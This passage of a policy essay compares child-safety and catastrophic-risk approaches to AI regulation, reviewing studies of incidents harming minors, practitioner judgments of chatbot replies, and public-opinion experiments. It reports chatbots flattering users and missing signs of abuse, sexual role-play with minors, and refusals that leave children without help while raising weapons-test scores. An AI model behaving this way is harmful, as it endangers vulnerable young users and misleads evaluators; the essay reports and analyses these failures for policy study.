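Auditors also need better evidence than a company's own statistics. In *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), Iyer, who has worked on content moderation at Meta, explains that a company can lower its count of rule violations because it wrote the rules. For example, "nice sweater" doesn't violate a policy on bullying, even if the writer means it cruelly. Iyer would instead ask users whether anyone had bullied them. Such surveys could reveal harm to children that a company's figures leave out, but not how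 close a model had come to helping someone build a weapon.

Incident reporting for child safety and wider AI risks is easier to combine, provided the law counts small-scale harms as well as large ones. The death of one child falls far below the threshold in California's SB 53, whereas Utah's HB 286 would have required reports of both small-scale and large-scale harms.

Whistleblower protection is probably the measure that carries over best between child safety and wider AI risks. An employee who sees managers ignore a warning needs the same protection against dismissal whatever the warning is about, and can speak up before a product's release. But a statute that protects only reports of catastrophic danger would not cover an engineer who reports a chatbot's sexual role-play with minors.

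A duty of care towards users covers a child who talks to a chatbot, but not obviously the victims of a biological attack, most of whom would never have used the model. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay, as Character.AI's bankruptcy illustrates, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. But lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, and any evidence of hurried testing in them would interest both camps.

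Weiss calls age assurance "the linchpin" of most regulation for children. It lets a company apply protective settings to children's accounts, but it doesn't stop an adult terrorist from using the model. Banning companions for minors also doesn't change the model or protect adults.

Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, prefers safety by design, which regulates how companies build their products instead of the harms that follow. She thinks this works better against risks that nobody has yet imagined. It would also help adults, because flattery works on them too. In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) likewise argue that protecting the people least able to protect themselves tends to make systems safer for everyone. Both arguments are about people who use or encounter these products, so they apply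 less to someone who never uses a chatbot but could die in an attack that another person planned with one.

### Patchworks and moral panic

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, told Transformer that separate laws for separate risks could become a patchwork. According to the article, such laws might also pull companies in different directions and leave gaps in coverage. Brundage would prefer federal transparency and audit rules for frontier companies that cover risks to children among others. Those rules would apply to OpenAI but miss many companion apps, because their makers do not train frontier models.

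The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, also warns of a patchwork of state laws, but it wants less regulation. In its report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots. Ambrose argues that every new technology sets off a reflex to "protect the children", and that legislators are now copying social media rules that did not work. Ambrose advises against checking every user's age, banning chatbots for all minors, setting time limits and treating sycophancy as a scapegoat. The recommended alternatives are an optional signal that parents set on a child's device, better parental controls and measures for conversations about suicide. Ambrose accepts that recent deaths and violence establish "a clear need for effective chatbot regulations".

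A warning about moral panic is fair when applied to a ban or a universal age check, which restrict everyone because of harm to an unknown number of people. It applies much less to testing and incident reports, which would help establish whether the alarm is justified. Ambrose's lists of what to do and what to avoid don't mention testing, incident reports or independent audits. A legislature that followed this advice would avoid the bluntest measures, but it would also set up almost nothing that could help with wider AI risks.

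Livingstone rejected one alternative to regulating design, which is to teach children not to trust systems they will probably use for decades. Sycophancy is also a real concern. One practitioner who works with vulnerable young people suggested that an overly agreeable chatbot may miss signs of abuse.

### What ordinary safety tests miss

Developers commonly test a model by sending it difficult prompts and checking whether each answer contains forbidden material. Two studies from 2026 suggest this method misses much of what harms children.

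Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system had harmed a minor or plausibly could have. Most came from an incident monitor run by the OECD. For each, the researchers recorded the type of harm and the one failure most directly involved. They attributed 779 incidents, or 59%, to the way people and organisations designed, deployed or governed the product around the model. Misuse accounted for 297, the model's own technical failures for 196 and privacy failures for 59. A third of all incidents involved sexualised depictions or sexual exploitation.

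The failure most relevant to companion chatbots, excessive reliance or misleadingly human-like design, accounted for 146 incidents. Jiao and colleagues put Sewell Setzer's death in this group. They point out that a relationship can do harm over months without any single reply being unacceptable, so a test that scores replies one at a time would not detect it. This is a good argument about emotional dependence, but a less complete account of Sewell's case, because his mother also alleged sexual messages, which an ordinary content test could have caught.

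The counts need some caution, partly because journalists report fake nude images and deaths more readily than slow-growing dependence. The collection also covers much more than chatbots, including video recommendations, a robotaxi and a school security system that mistook a bag of chips for a gun. Two researchers independently classified a sample and agreed only moderately on the type of failure. Their score was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 is the usual minimum for firm conclusions. Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional.

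A more basic limit is that the study did not record how the systems had performed in safety tests. So although it shows that many incidents arose from things a test of the model would not examine, it doesn't show that the models involved had passed such tests.

Jiao and colleagues recommend that frontier developers handle systemic risks and disclosure, while the companies that offer products to children handle age assurance, design limits and crisis procedures. They base this division on earlier research, not on their own data. The division partly addresses Brundage's point, since separate duties leave fewer gaps if each falls on the company able to carry it out. Jiao and colleagues also propose adding details such as the child's age band to existing reporting schemes, including the European Union's, instead of creating a separate channel for children. One system could then record both a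 chatbot's effect on a teenager and a frontier model's near miss.

The other study, *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners in the United States. The researchers used an AI system to generate 100 scenarios involving imaginary young people. They chose 12 of the resulting messages, on problems such as abuse, bullying and eating disorders, and collected real chatbots' answers to them. Each practitioner saw two or three of the messages, with two answers to each, and judged whether the answers would leave the child better or worse off.

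In one message, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. A chatbot that suggested presents produced no forbidden material but missed the danger. One practitioner linked this to the chatbot's tendency to please users. Other answers told children to confide in a parent, who might have caused the problem. The practitioners generally preferred answers that asked for more context, showed some warmth and directed the child to a trusted adult or a suitable service.

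Practitioners also thought a refusal could do harm. A child who has struggled to ask for help may decide that asking is pointless if a chatbot refuses. Yet many safety tests count refusals as successes. This complicates the claim that one set of tests can serve both child safety and wider AI safety, because refusal is often the right answer to a request for help with a biological weapon. A developer that trained its model to refuse more often could improve its score on weapons tests while making the model worse at helping frightened children.

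The interviews do not measure how often chatbots fail in these ways. The conversations were invented and consisted of one message and one answer, so they could not reproduce a months-long relationship. The practitioners also disagreed. When a chatbot advised a child to go to their mother, one thought the advice could be very dangerous and another approved of it. Most of the authors work at Microsoft, which sells chatbots, though their findings are unflattering to the industry.

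Better tests would not settle what to do when a system fails them. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that, for most risks, researchers had only proposed safeguards. Developers and researchers had built few of them and evaluated even fewer. The evaluations often measured technical accuracy instead of protection from harm. Legislators can therefore require "reasonable" safeguards before anyone has good evidence about which ones work.

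### Whether one danger distracts from the other

Shared rules would be less useful if public concern about one danger reduced concern about the other. Critics of the catastrophic-risk camp have long said that talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

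The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and opening lines about existential threats, present harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter. The third experiment included all three ratings.

Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause them by 0.18 points.

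Only the second experiment gave any hint that reading about existential threats distracts people from present harms. Participants who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment did not reproduce this result, and participants in all its groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

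This is good evidence against a simple form of the critics' claim. Still, reading five headlines is little exposure compared with years of news coverage. People giving separate ratings can also rate every risk as worrying, while legislatures and foundations have to divide limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds the wider claim "largely unsupported" too, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown, though it could still be lower than it would have been otherwise.

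*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments to argue that people should usually assume claims of distraction are false. The experiments cannot support so broad a rule. In a University of Zurich announcement, Gilardi himself concluded that public debate should make room for both present and future problems.

Campaigners who start with child safety depend more on the reverse effect, which is how stories about present harms change people's worry about catastrophe. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about present harms, so the data could help to measure this effect, but the article does not report the result.

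The closest evidence comes from internet searches. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when stories about suicides linked to chatbots became prominent. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low even after well-publicised warnings from leading scientists. This suggests that stories about children can create interest in regulation, but there is no sign that the interest then spreads to extinction risk. The evidence is also limited to one burst of searches after one set of news stories, and the researchers acknowledge that such data are volatile.

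### The dispute over leading with concrete harms

Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. In June 2025, before the Raines sued OpenAI, the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% worried that their child might befriend one. Respondents still ranked AI well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

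Seismic then tested 18 campaign messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so their exact wording mattered less.

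Existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that it did so in every demographic group, but their detailed results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophe that people could picture, did better than those about inequality or mental health, so the public did not simply prefer present harms to catastrophic ones.

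This method forces people to choose, so it is good at ranking messages, but it cannot show whether anyone would write to a legislator. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk scored low because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers they cannot connect with their own lives. The researchers admit that they inferred these explanations from other fields and have not tested them on AI.

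They conclude that campaigners should begin with jobs, children and relationships and then connect these to testing, audits, liability, transparency and whistleblower protection, because they do not expect the connection to happen by itself. They worry that a campaign could stall at age restrictions or "symbolic bans", which calm the public without giving regulators any new capacity. The table above supports this worry, because the measures easiest to explain to a parent often have the least effect on catastrophic risk.

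Anton Leicht, the commentator who fears that a popular movement will drop extinction risk, sees a problem with the coalition partners as well as the measures. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* quotes his argument that environmental and labour groups will win when interests conflict because they have larger lobbies and memberships. Its author, Shakeel Hashim, describes safety concerns as "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI.

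Hashim's example is a bill to halt data centre construction, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in spring 2026. Sanders spoke at length about existential risk. Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential", but about deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement. People who campaign against catastrophic risk could therefore see their vocabulary spread but lose its original meaning.

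That coalition was about electricity and jobs, but the same thing can happen in a children's campaign, even without pressure from a larger partner. Encode itself left catastrophic risk out of the 2025 letters on children and the federal ban. If a campaign never mentions a danger, its new supporters have no reason to defend the rules that address it.

Hashim nevertheless thinks that joining a populist movement may be the only way to get existential risk considered at all, because he doubts that expert proposals alone can lead to strong rules. Weiss similarly thinks that concern for children has made safety part of a debate that was mostly about beating China.

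California offers some evidence for each view. Adam's Law went beyond age limits and included risk assessments before release and independent audits. Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped concern about children would lead to such measures. But these measures cover only risks to children, and extending them to weapons or loss of control would take another law. California already had rules on catastrophic risk in SB 53, which Newsom had signed a year earlier. SB 53 came before the state's first companion chatbot law and did not grow out of it.
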